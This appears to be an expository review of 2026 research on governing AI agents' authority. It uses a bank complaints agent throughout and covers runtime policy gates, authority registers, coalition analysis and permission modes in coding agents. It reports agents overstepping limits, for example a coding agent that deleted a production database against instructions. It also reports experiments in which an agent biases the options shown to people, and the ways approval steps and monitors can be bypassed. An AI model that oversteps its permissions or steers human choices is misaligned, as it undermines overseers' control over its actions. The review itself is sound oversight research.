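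The separation of functions makes it harder for one faulty component to authorise its own mistakes, and no one may hold more than one of the five service keys that sign policies, decisions, tokens and records. But if the holder of a valid key signs a malicious policy, the checkpoint cannot distinguish it from a legitimate one. Goujon also concedes that his planned measurements would miss anything an agent does under the identity of a human or a script. An employee who lends the agent her login would therefore defeat the attribution the model depends on. The book is a preprint without peer review or empirical results, and its response times are design targets.

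### Registers of machine authority

A more familiar approach starts with the organisation. Many firms already have a table of who may approve which spending and up to what amount. A Machine Decision Authority Matrix extends this to software by listing the decisions machines may execute, in which areas and within what limits, for the board to approve. The bank's matrix might include these entries:

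| Decision | What the agent may do | Limit | Who may change this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a fee that the records show was wrong | Decide and pay | €200 per payment, €2,000 a day | Complaints committee |
| Make a goodwill payment | Recommend | None, because a person decides | Complaints committee |
| Close a customer's account | Nothing | Not applicable | Board |

An entry like the first would establish who permitted the refunds and who can change the limit. AAM/5C's tokens establish this only if the policy behind them is sound. But the matrix cannot stop a payment, so an approved limit has no effect unless the payment system enforces it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the reverse problem, in which organisations implicitly decide what their agents may do through the access they grant at deployment. The software then enforces a limit that nobody has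 approved.

*Provable Authority* tries to connect the two. Before issuing a credential, its protocol looks up the agent's authority in the same versioned register the organisation uses for its human delegates. If the committee lowers the limit to €100 on Monday, a request for €150 on Tuesday fails. An auditor can later find out which version applied. The bank would also not need separate rules for clerks and agents, which could let a clerk with a €100 limit have the agent pay €200 for her.

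### What a valid credential proves

A valid token shows that someone with the right cryptographic key issued its terms and that nobody has altered them. If the payment system also checks the expiry, the revocation list and the details of the payment, the bank can show that the payment matched terms still in force. Surapani and colleagues argue that this does not prove a person understood and intended the particular result, and that more cryptography cannot prove it either. For example, a manager who signs an authorisation for an agent to "settle fee complaints" may not have intended it to refund a correct fee.

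The token also doesn't show that the grant was wise. A person can sign a €200 limit with no condition about the bank's records as easily as a more careful grant. Requiring several people to authorise a grant, which *Overlaying Governance* calls group delegation, may catch some bad terms if later signatories check the terms themselves.

Whether the person granting authority was entitled to grant it is a separate question. If the contractor who typed 200 into the settings page had administrator access, the software would issue a valid token even if the contractor had no right to grant that authority. *Delegation Rights* proposes limiting an agent to the rights its user already has, which a system can enforce if a register records those rights. But whoever writes the register must also be entitled to do so. The chain of authority eventually ends outside the software, in a board resolution, a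 contract or a law, and an auditor has to read that document to know whether the authority was real.

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. They warn that such surveys may reflect selection bias or commercial interests, so the figure is only indicative.

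A valid credential cannot establish that an agent followed its purpose, and the original refund is an example of this too. Suppose the token permits refunds only for confirmed errors. The agent classifies the foreign-exchange fee as a confirmed error and requests €150, and the payment system finds that the amount, account and expiry date are valid. If the system relies on the agent's classification, the condition in the token has no effect. Only a separate check against the price list would enforce it. Surapani and colleagues' checklist for deployments includes whether any authorisation depends on the model's output being truthful about its intent, and they believe most current deployments would do badly on this item.

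## How software decides whether an agent may take an action

A check against the price list would have stopped the €150 refund, because the foreign-exchange fee was correct. Such a check is a runtime policy, a machine-readable rule that software applies while the agent is working. When the agent proposes a payment, a separate program compares it with the rules before any money moves, then allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. The program only has to assess each proposed payment, not predict how the agent will handle a complaint.

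### Why an instruction is not a check

The bank could instead write "never refund a correct fee" in the agent's prompt, the language model's instructions. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The model that misread the fee would also have to detect its own error, and nothing would stop the payment if it didn't. Baracaldo describes a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing, and argues that proper access controls could have prevented this.

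Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, accept that instructions make violations less likely, but they may not always do so. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested language models that draft plans for responding to security incidents. Adding the same policy text to the prompt reduced the share of GPT's runs that broke the policy from 54% to 47%, but raised Claude's from 36% to 87%. These figures come from one family of prompts, so they don't show that instructions generally increase violations. But the bank would have to test whether its instruction helped.

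### What happened when researchers added a check

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an agent on 50 simulated airline service tasks. The agent had a document with the airline's rules, but the booking software accepted any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the rules forbade. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

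Reddy and colleagues then added four small programs called gates. Each compared a proposed change with the current data and one of the airline's rules. The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from one gate, which blocked ineligible cancellations and was right all 161 times it intervened. Another gate was right only 5% of the times it intervened. At the bank, a gate with that accuracy would hold up 19 legitimate refunds for every mistaken one.

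Most runs still failed, partly because blocking a forbidden action doesn't help the agent find a permitted one. The gates also added little in a retail test, where the tools already enforced their own rules. The main results are for GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that experiment. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested gates on the same benchmark and found no significant effect.

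A gate can reliably block the specific violation it encodes, but its benefit depends on how often the agent attempts that violation and how well the gate is written. The price-list check looks promising if mistaken fee refunds are common and the list is accurate.

### Judging an action by what came before it

A gate that checks each payment separately can't enforce the bank's daily cap of €2,000. If the agent makes ten payments of €190, each is under the €200 limit for a single payment, and they total €1,900. An eleventh would bring the total to €2,090 and breach the cap, but the gate would allow it because it is also under €200.

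Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a rule as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

A is the agent, including what the organisation has registered about it. P is the path of steps the agent has already taken in the task, and s\* is the action it proposes next. Σ is information shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. For the daily cap, it is 1 if the day's payments plus the proposed payment exceed €2,000, and 0 otherwise. The same inputs must give the same result so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

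Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A prompt doesn't fit the definition, because it influences what the agent proposes but doesn't evaluate the proposal.

The eleven payments would probably settle eleven separate complaints, each a new task with its own path. Σ therefore has to include an up-to-date running total. Kyvvu, a company to which two of the paper's authors belong, has built a version of the system in which changes to Σ may take a moment to reach every agent. Two simultaneous payments could then together exceed the cap, unless the bank reserves each amount first, as in *Provable Authority*.

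Other rules depend on the order of steps within one task. A bank's agent may need to read customers' statements and to send emails, but the bank wouldn't want it to read a statement and then email an outsider about it. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, a message to an outsider scores higher the more sensitive the data the agent has already read. *Sapien* (2026) uses stricter logic, allowing an action only if the steps so far, followed by that action, could begin a permitted sequence.

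*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) tested what happens without such a memory. With only a plain list of allowed actions as a check, the agent reached a forbidden state in 33 of 48 cases that involved drift. The researchers constructed these cases, so the figure shows that the weakness exists but doesn't estimate how often it would matter in a real firm.

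When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Depending on v, the software lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" it, for example by giving the agent a hint or asking a person. The organisation chooses the thresholds. It also limits the expected number of violations and tries to get as much useful work done as possible within that limit, because if the only aim were to avoid violations, the best system would block everything.

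The formula can block too many actions. If a payment has a 5% chance of violating each of ten rules, v is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can add up this way. But the 40% is correct only if the violations are independent. If all ten rules depend on the same fact, such as the customer's account being new, the true probability could be as low as 5%.

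The scores also have to be accurate probabilities, so that about seven in ten actions scored 0.7 are violations. Kaptein and colleagues call this the central open problem, and Kyvvu treats its scores only as indications of severity. The paper reports no experiment. The bank's two limits avoid this problem because a payment either exceeds them or doesn't.

A check also has to be impossible to bypass. An agent that can write and run its own code might contact the payment system directly, so the bank would have to make that system reject any request that had not passed the check. The bank would also have to decide what happens if the checking software crashes. Reddy and colleagues' gates let the action through in that case, which suited an experiment. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking the action wherever regulation requires a guarantee. A refund can usually wait until the software is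 working again.

Finally, the rules need facts that don't come from the agent. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposal against trusted records and a journal of earlier events, and does not treat text returned by a tool as evidence. *LedgerAgent* (2026) keeps a separate record of a customer-service task, drawn partly from what the user has told the agent, and checks proposed changes against it. The method made agents more consistent in four areas of customer service, but such a record might include a customer's false claim that the bank has already admitted its mistake.

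### Three designs for the checking software

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* presents AgenticRei, which attaches duties to permissions. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) propose AgentBound, which requires three sets of rules to agree. Both systems assess an action the agent has already chosen. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) start earlier, with the options an agent presents to a person.

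| | AgenticRei | AgentBound | Selection as Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The agent, the action, the resource and any credentials | The action, its details, its declared risk and the context | Options from outside software, with the agent's scores and reasons |
| Decision rule | An explicit permission must apply, and stated priorities resolve conflicts | The most restrictive of three verdicts wins | Fixed filters remove options, and a weighted lottery chooses among the rest |
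| Output | Permit, prohibit or deny by default, plus any duties | Permit, review or deny, plus any conditions | A short list in random order, or no list |
| Record | The rule applied, the credentials' issuers and the policy version | A signed receipt with all three verdicts and the versions of the rules | A log of each stage |
| Published test | Response times only | None | 15 tasks with simulated attacks |

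#### AgenticRei: permissions that carry duties

Suppose the bank prohibits the agent from paying more than €200 but permits larger payments approved by the head of complaints. Both rules apply to an approved refund of €350, so the policy must state which takes priority. The permission can carry an obligation, such as informing the finance team within a day, and a dispensation can waive that obligation in certain cases. Common commercial policy languages can express the permission and the prohibition but have no built-in way to express the obligation.

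AgenticRei also applies rules to whole categories. A ban on reading health information covers a new kind of medical record as soon as someone classifies it as health information, without any change to the rule.

The paper aims to prevent "authority creep", in which a firm gradually relaxes an agent's limits until a cautious pilot project has become a powerful system that nobody decided to create. Under AgenticRei, the €200 limit is part of the policy, and each record includes a digital fingerprint of the policy in force, so an auditor could see that the policy had changed before a particular payment. However, the fingerprint doesn't prevent an unauthorised person from changing the limit, and the log is not tamper-evident.

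AgenticRei guarantees less about duties than about permissions. It always issues a duty when it should, but the agent receives the duty as text and might not act on it. A separate component monitors the deadline and alerts someone if it passes. AgenticRei also assesses each action on its own, so it would not detect that an eleventh payment of €190 exceeded a daily limit unless another system supplied the day's total.

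Any action without an explicit permission is forbidden. This is safe, but it's easy to forget a permission, and the paper's payments example seems to be missing one. It prohibits high-value payments and permits payments that a treasury officer has approved, but it has no rule for ordinary payments, so on its own it would block them.

In preliminary measurements on one machine, a decision took under 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a payment. But the paper doesn't test whether the rules prevent mistakes, and the prototype only simulates credential verification.

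#### AgentBound: three authorities and the strictest verdict

AgentBound's first authority is the permission delegated to the agent, such as a credential that allows refunds of up to €200. The second is a "behavioral constitution", a set of rules signed by the agent's owner. The third is a "site action contract", which describes what an action does in the system that carries it out, including whether anyone can undo it.

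For the €150 refund, the credential and the contract might permit the payment, while the constitution requires a review because the disputed fee matches the price list. The strictest verdict applies, so a person has to review the refund. For a €350 refund, the credential would produce a denial that the head of complaints could not reverse by approving the payment. Someone would have to grant the agent wider authority before it could pay, whereas in the AgenticRei example her approval was enough. AgentBound protects the bank better against a manager who exceeds her powers, but it is slower when the exception is legitimate.

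The strictness has a cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that each authority wrongly holds up 5% of legitimate payments and that their mistakes are independent. The share held up is then

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

If 1,029 of the bank's 1,050 daily payments are legitimate, about 147 of them would wait for human review, more than the 105 payments the bank's reviewer can check properly in a day. If all three authorities held up the same payments, the number would fall to about 51.

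The agent and the checking service both sign a receipt for each decision. An auditor can retrieve the versions of the rules that applied and rerun the decision. This record is stronger than AgenticRei's, which leaves out some of the facts needed to reproduce a decision. But rerunning a decision with the same inputs repeats any mistake in them. If the receipt wrongly describes the foreign-exchange fee as an error, the auditor will get the same verdict as the software.

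Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not published results. The benchmark would measure how often the verdict is correct and what share of violations gets through, with and without each authority. Those comparisons could show whether the third authority catches enough violations to justify the extra delays. The bank would also need to know how many legitimate payments the system held up.

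#### Selection as Power: who chooses the options

Sending a case to a person doesn't help much if the agent has already narrowed the person's choices. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, who work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, call this influence "selection power". Their design lets the agent reason about the options but not decide which ones the person sees.

In a version for the complaints desk, the process would run as follows:

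1. Software outside the agent generates more options than the employee needs, including an apology without a refund.
2. The agent scores every option and gives reasons for and against it.
3. A program with fixed rules removes prohibited and weak options, keeps a variety of the rest, and draws the final list by a weighted lottery.
4. Another program checks that the reasons and required warnings are present and shuffles the order.

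The software commits to the random numbers for the lottery before the agent scores anything, but keeps them secret until the scoring is finished, so the agent can't adjust its scores to fit the draw.

The experiment covered fraud detection, payment system monitoring and quarterly business reviews, with five tasks in each. The options were AI tools for financial work, described by features such as risk and stability. The researchers tested the full design and 12 variants against five kinds of manipulation. Most of the variants removed or tightened a safeguard. An attack succeeded if it biased the options shown without causing the system to block them.

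Attacks on the full design succeeded 45.3% of the time. Across all the tests, exaggerating the scores of a favoured option worked 83.3% of the time, while manipulating the order of the list never worked. Removing the rule on variety raised the overall success rate to 57.3%. Revealing the random numbers to the agent left the rate at 45.3%, so keeping them secret made no visible difference overall. A very strict limit on risk and an additional disclosure requirement each reduced successful attacks to zero, but only by blocking every run.

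The researchers also measured how far the most favoured option's chance of appearing exceeded an equal share. The excess averaged 0.814 for the full design, which implies that this option appeared more than 81% of the time. They argue that the design still succeeds because the agent can't guarantee a result, but that would probably not reassure a manager who wanted a balanced list very much.

The paper claims an improvement over conventional systems, but it reports no results for a system with none of the safeguards. The experiment also ran each combination only a few times and involved no people. It shows that the design can be built, but not that employees would make better decisions with it.

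The lottery also doesn't suit some decisions. If the bank owes the customer exactly €150, paying that amount should always be on the list. The design still leaves some power over selection with the people who write the software that generates the options, since they can leave one out.

### Turning a legal duty into a rule

All three designs need rules precise enough for software to apply, and laws are often not that precise. Baracaldo distinguishes strict policies, such as a list of forbidden words, from fuzzy ones, such as a ban on hateful speech. Regulations such as the GDPR and the AI Act are even harder for software to apply, because people must first break them down into smaller rules.

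A duty to treat customers fairly might become several rules. One could require the same refund for the same overcharge, which software can check by comparing amounts. Another could require a clear explanation when the bank refuses a refund. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), this kind of structural check cannot cover rules about the meaning of free text. Sapien lets a language model judge whether such rules are met, but that brings back some of the uncertainty the separate check was meant to remove.

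Even a precise rule may settle a legal question too early. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions with legal or "similarly significant" effects. To enforce it, the bank would have to list the decisions that count. The software would then apply the list to every customer, even one whose circumstances would have led a court to a different answer.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that their framework fits the AI Act well because its log of decisions serves Article 12 and its pause for human approval serves Article 14. The first match is more convincing, since software can verify that an approval exists but not that the person considered the case. Kaptein and colleagues accept that sending every action to a person would technically satisfy Article 14 but defeat its purpose.

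Translation is also laborious. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* acknowledges that writing its rules requires expertise in both governance and logic, and suggests that a language model could draft them for formal verification. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which generates workflows from written policies, warns that the workflows may repeat mistakes in the policies or add restrictions the policies don't contain, so the policies' owners have to review them. Mathematical proof can't replace that review. LEANGUARD includes proofs that its software applies each rule according to the rule's formal meaning, but they don't show that the formal rule expresses what the law requires.

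### When the software enforces the wrong rule

Suppose the bank's price list gives the foreign-exchange fee as 3%, but the customers' contracts set it at 2%. The agent proposes refunding the difference, and the price-list check blocks every refund because the fees charged match the list. The check works as designed, and the records show that the bank followed its policy each time. Without the check, at least some customers might have got their money back.

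Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound depends entirely on the quality of its rules. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule in "flag-only" mode first, in which the software records what it would have refused but refuses nothing. This could reveal the mistake if someone compared the flagged refunds with the contracts, but if they used the price list again, the rule would appear correct.

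The customers are more likely to notice, since they have the contracts. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a service agent can follow its policy and still leave the people affected with no way to challenge the result. If a customer's appeal goes back to the agent, the same check will refuse it again, so she would need to reach someone who can read the contract, pay the refund despite the rule, and have the price list corrected.

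## How to measure who can make an action happen

Someone at the bank may be able to pay that customer despite the rule, but the organisation chart might not show who. The head of complaints may be entitled to overrule the check but have no access to the payment system, while a technician who maintains the system could send the money. Effective authority, the ability to make an action happen, depends on how the bank's people, passwords and software work together. Two preprints from August and September 2026 propose ways to determine who has it.

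### What settings and approval steps conceal

Permission settings can mislead, even though software enforces them and they look more reliable than job titles. A setting that looks narrow can grant broad power. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% had rules covering whole programming languages, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice", though someone who allowed Python may have thought of it as a single tool.

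A broad rule of this kind also weakens any approval step, because the commands it allows never reach the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which an AI classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. The software suspends the broadest rules in this mode, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves the mode, so the same settings file can give the agent different powers in different sessions.

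An approval step also covers only one route to a result. Suppose the bank requires a second signature for refunds but lets the same employee make "account corrections" alone. The employee can then pay out the same money without a second signature by entering it as a correction.

### The groups that can make a payment

Both preprints therefore start from an outcome, such as money reaching a customer's account, and look for every group that could bring it about. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) calls such a group a minimal sufficient coalition if it would lose that ability if any member left. Its main example is a bank compensating a customer, in three versions.

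| Version | What the participants can do | Minimal sufficient coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | The case handler has no access to payments | None |
| B | The case handler can pay directly | {case handler} |
| C | The case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve one | {case handler, payment reviewer} |

In version A, the system cannot compensate anyone, however strong the claim. In version B, the case handler can pay compensation alone. If the case handler is the complaints agent, version B describes the bank that sent the mistaken €150. In version C, the payment requires a contribution from both participants. A request or an approval counts as a contribution, but the outcome occurs only when the money arrives.

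A minimal coalition need not be the smallest one. Suppose that in version C an IT administrator can also pay customers by herself. The bank then has two minimal sufficient coalitions, {administrator} and {case handler, payment reviewer}. The pair is still minimal because neither member can pay without the other. But the reviewer can no longer be sure that her refusal will stop a payment. To be sure, she would have to belong to every minimal sufficient coalition.

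The method covers every situation the settings allow, including rare ones. If the payment system skips the reviewer whenever her queue is full, the case handler alone is a sufficient coalition, even if this happens only on the last day of the month.

### Nine powers and who controls them

To look for coalitions, Wu and colleagues first distinguish nine powers that words such as "authorised" tend to conflate. Six of them are easy to find in a single refund.

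| Power | At the bank | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent suggests a €150 refund | Whether anyone permits it |
| Approval | An employee confirms this particular refund | Whether the money will move |
| Command | Software instructs the payment system to pay | Whether the payment system will do so |
| Veto | A fraud filter refuses the payment | Whether the money can leave by another route |
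| Execution | A group has everything it needs to make the payment happen | Whether the payment is authorised or correct |
| Evidence | Someone writes, keeps, deletes or certifies the record | Whether the record is true |

The other three concern rules: deciding who is permitted to pay, applying the current rules to a case, and changing the rules.

Execution is unlike the rest because it belongs to whichever group has all the necessary contributions, not to the component that acts last. The payment system moves the money, but it can't do so without a valid instruction. Control of the evidence is largely independent of control of the payment. In one of the preprint's invented comparisons, the same groups can release software in two systems, but in one system the group that can release it can also suppress every contrary record and choose the official account. A bank in that position could know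 exactly who can make a payment and still be unable to find out what happened.

Some people who can make an action happen never appear in the normal workflow. Whoever updates the payment software may be able to change its limits, and whoever restores lost passwords may be able to act as the account holders. Wu and colleagues therefore treat updates, credential recovery, overrides and maintenance access as possible steps towards the outcome, and add the people who control those steps to the coalition.

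Wu and colleagues also count trust domains instead of people or machines. A trust domain is everything under the same control, for instance because one team administers it or holds its keys. Suppose a large refund needs approval from any two of three managers, followed by a release from the finance department. If the managers control their own credentials, there are three minimal sufficient coalitions, each consisting of two managers and finance. If one IT desk can reset all three managers' credentials, it can supply both approvals. They would treat the desk and the managers as one domain, which needs only finance to complete the refund, even though the organisation chart would still show three approvers.

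Another of their examples is an AI agent making a bank transfer. If one team controls the agent, the policy service, the payment interface and the connection to the ledger, that team is a sufficient coalition by itself. If a second team controls the final check, including its rules and updates, neither team can make the transfer alone. Both versions have the same number of components, so a diagram of the software could look the same for both.

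A second domain may add little protection even when it is necessary. For example, suppose that signing a message always requires both a client to request the signature and a hardware device to produce it. If the device signs whenever it receives the right inputs, and the client controls all of those inputs, the device is not an independent check.

### A vendor's analysis of its own device

The preprint applies this method to one real design, a signing device from the Chinese security company Havenlon. Its ordinary route to a signature needs five trust domains:

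- the computer that sends the request
- the user who signs it
- a cloud service that also signs it
- a component that checks both signatures
- a component that holds the key and produces the final signature

When Wu and colleagues count certificate replacement, the known minimum falls to three, because the user and the cloud service are no longer needed. The computer that sends the request still can't produce the signature alone. But the device's documents describe joint authorisation by the user and the cloud service, and a buyer who relied on them would need to ask who may replace the certificates.

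Three is only the smallest number found so far. The analysis used source code and design documents, not a device in operation, and did not determine whether firmware updates, recovery procedures or the manufacturer's access would let a smaller group succeed. It also assumed that different parties control the checking and signing components, though the documents don't establish this.

All three authors work for Havenlon, which funded the research. The preprint is not peer reviewed, and its source material is not public, so outsiders can't verify either number. The result is somewhat more credible because it reflects badly on the vendor's design, but it concerns one action on one device. The comparisons involving managers, transfers and software releases are invented. They show that the method can distinguish such cases, but they don't show that such cases are common.

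### Scoring three coding agents

Chen and colleagues tested three coding agents that people already use, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They put together a set of 599 outcomes, such as reading a protected file, changing someone's access rights or deploying software, and examined 13 configurations of the agents. Each outcome has its own test of completion. For example, a deletion counts only if the target files are gone and certain other files remain, and a deployment only if the running application has changed.

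The researchers supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves. Their results therefore show what becomes possible when a reviewer agrees, not how often one does.

Three formulas summarise the coalitions. Let N be the number of outcomes in the portfolio and R the number that are possible under a given configuration. System authority is the share that is possible:

v = R ÷ N.

Authority separation is the average number of participants needed. If m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition that can bring about outcome x, then

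m̄ = Σ m(x) ÷ R,

where the sum covers only the possible outcomes. Finally, each participant p has a score of its own:

a(p) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1/d(p, x).

Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition that includes p, and the sum covers the whole portfolio. A participant earns 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one partner, ⅓ if it needs two, and nothing if it belongs to no such coalition. (Chen and colleagues call participants "principals", a word that elsewhere usually means the people an agent acts for.)

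For example, suppose a portfolio contains four outcomes: reading a customer's statement, changing her address, paying her a refund and closing her account. The bank's agent can do the first two alone, needs a reviewer for the refund and cannot close the account. System authority is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Separation is (1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 1.33. The agent scores (1 + 1 + ½) ÷ 4 = 0.625, and the reviewer scores ½ ÷ 4 = 0.125.

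The table gives the results for nine of the 13 configurations.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes, out of 599 | Need one participant | Need two | Need three | Separation | Main assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
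| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini, Default with AI review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini, Yolo with AI review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 | 0.121 |

#### Codex: nearly the same outcomes, fewer participants

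The name "Full Access" suggests that the agent can do much more than in the mode where it asks for approval. By Chen and colleagues' count it can do almost exactly the same things, 599 outcomes instead of 597. What changes is who has to take part. When Codex asks for approval, its assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and needs the user for another 279, so its score is

(318 + 279/2) ÷ 599 ≈ 0.764.

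The user is needed for 279 of the outcomes but cannot bring about any of them alone, and scores 0.233. Under Full Access, the assistant can bring about 100% of outcomes alone, up from 53%, and its score rises to 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that the mode concentrates authority instead of expanding it.

That conclusion depends partly on giving every outcome the same weight. The two outcomes that only Full Access allows, changing a password and activating a group membership, make up 0.3% of the portfolio, but control over a password could matter more than permission to read dozens of files. The formulas allow other weights, and a bank would want a €20,000 payment to count for more than viewing the price list. But someone would have to choose those weights, and the scores would then partly reflect that person's judgment.

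A third Codex mode replaces the user with an AI reviewer called Guardian. The assistant's score and the average separation stay the same, but Guardian scores 0.457, almost twice the user's score. It reviews the same 279 outcomes and can also bring about 134 others by itself, most of which involve reading something. A firm that installs an AI reviewer as a check may also be adding a participant that can act. The assistant's and Guardian's scores sum to more than 1 because they measure what each could do, not shares of a fixed total.

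#### Two modes called "Plan"

OpenCode and Gemini both have a mode called Plan, but only Gemini's reduces the number of outcomes the agent can bring about, from 552 to 76. In OpenCode, the agent can bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the ordinary Build mode, and a single participant is enough for each of them. A manager might still reasonably assume from the name that an agent in Plan mode only makes plans.

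OpenCode's mode restricts one way of changing files but leaves others that produce the same results, while Gemini's mode removes the general tool for running commands, on which most of the outcomes depend. The manager would have to check which ways of producing those outcomes remain to know which kind of restriction she had chosen.

The contrast is too large to result from the choice of portfolio alone, but the exact figures depend on that choice. Gemini's Plan mode can still read files, so a portfolio with more reading tasks would have given it a higher score without any change to the product. A bank would need its own portfolio, with outcomes such as a refund above €200 or a refund of a correct fee. If that portfolio omitted changes to the limit itself, the scores would not show who could make them.

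#### Layers of review in Gemini

Gemini's other modes allow the same 552 outcomes but differ in how many the user must confirm. The user must confirm 473 in Default mode but only seven in Yolo mode. Adding an AI reviewer raises the average number of participants by almost one in each mode. Eleven outcomes do not get the extra review because they are complete before it starts.

By this measure, Yolo with an AI reviewer has slightly more separation than Default with a human one, 1.993 against 1.857. The higher score does not make it safer, because the formula counts any reviewer as one extra participant, whether that is an attentive person, a tired one or a language model.

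### More agents or more checks

When an agent is added to a system, Chen and colleagues call the effect replication of authority if the new agent can bring about an outcome alone, and separation if the existing participant now needs the new agent's contribution. Two agents that can each pay a refund alone both score 1 for it, while an agent and a reviewer who need each other both score ½.

Codex's assistant can start further assistants, which inherit its permissions and have the same score. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant to look through code, yet it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Attenuation permits this because a delegate may receive as much authority as the delegator has. Gemini matches power to the job more closely. Its Investigator helper scores 0.115 without AI review, and its help assistant scores zero.

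If each of the bank's ten complaints agents can pay refunds on its own, any of them can make the same mistake, though a diagram of them may look like a team with checks and balances. To stop payments, the bank would have to disable all ten. If every payment needed the reviewer's approval, she could stop them all by refusing to give it.

### Possible, likely and permitted

A coalition shows that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. The rules may require two participants to agree even though one of them approves nearly everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, and that testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. An administrator may be able to pay customers without anyone else's approval for twenty years and never do so. Neither preprint tests whether systems with more separation cause less harm.

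The analysis can also miss a route. Finding another route can only add outcomes or reduce the number of participants needed, so AuthorityLens gives a lower bound on system authority and an upper bound on the number of participants. Individual scores are not bounded in this way, because a new route might raise the agent's score or show that the reviewer was never necessary.

The scores apply only to the versions Chen and colleagues examined. In September 2026 they privately reported weaknesses to OpenAI and OpenCode's developers, and any fixes could change the scores.

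AuthorityLens also holds the settings fixed while it measures a configuration. This makes the modes easy to compare, but the scores don't show who can switch between them. If an employee can change Codex from Ask for approval to Full Access, she can remove the need for her own approval. Wu and colleagues' method would count that switch as a step towards the outcome and include whoever controls it. It would also examine whether Codex's assistant and Guardian are under separate control. If one party could change both, their approvals might come from a single trust domain, although AuthorityLens counts two participants. The bank could use AuthorityLens to compare the products it might buy, then apply the broader method to the one it chose.

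Neither method measures legitimacy. The complaints committee may have approved version B of the bank, in which one participant can pay, for small refunds, while version C may exist only because a contractor left a box ticked. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the size of a coalition as a safety score, because members of a large coalition can collude or fail together. A bank that required five participants for every €150 refund would also keep many customers waiting for money it owed them.

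To find powers that nobody granted, the bank would have to compare the coalitions with its register of who may decide what. Suppose the register lists only the complaints committee as allowed to change the €200 limit, but the analysis shows that the supplier can change it alone. The bank can then remove that ungranted power or authorize it. If the register has no entry for the limit, the bank still learns that the supplier can change it, but not whether the supplier is allowed to.

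## Who sets the limits, and who answers when an agent exceeds them

If the bank discovers that its supplier can change the €200 limit, somebody has to decide whether the supplier may. That decision matters more than any single refund because whoever controls the limit controls every payment under it. In the University of Groningen thesis *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, Buiting (2026) proposes that organisations specify, monitor and revise an agent's authority for as long as they use the agent, and keep a versioned record of each decision. Buiting based the design on a literature review and a case study at the IT company CGI, then evaluated it by applying it to an example deployment, asking practitioners for their views and checking how well it would fit CGI. Buiting found the design coherent, but also found that firms often have only some of the internal arrangements it needs.

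### Writing, bending and ending the rules

The bank could allocate the main decisions about its complaints agent like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt or rewrite the policy | Complaints committee | Someone other than the drafter approves it |
| Approve an exception | Head of complaints | One customer at a time, with a reason |
| Widen a limit | Complaints committee | New evidence and an expiry date |
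| Narrow a limit or suspend the agent | Any manager on duty | The committee reviews the decision within days |
| Retire the agent | Complaints committee | Staff withdraw its credentials and take over open complaints |

The bank needs to count exceptions. One €350 refund for an unusual case is an exception, but if the head of complaints approves forty such refunds in a month, the bank in effect has a €350 limit that the committee never adopted.

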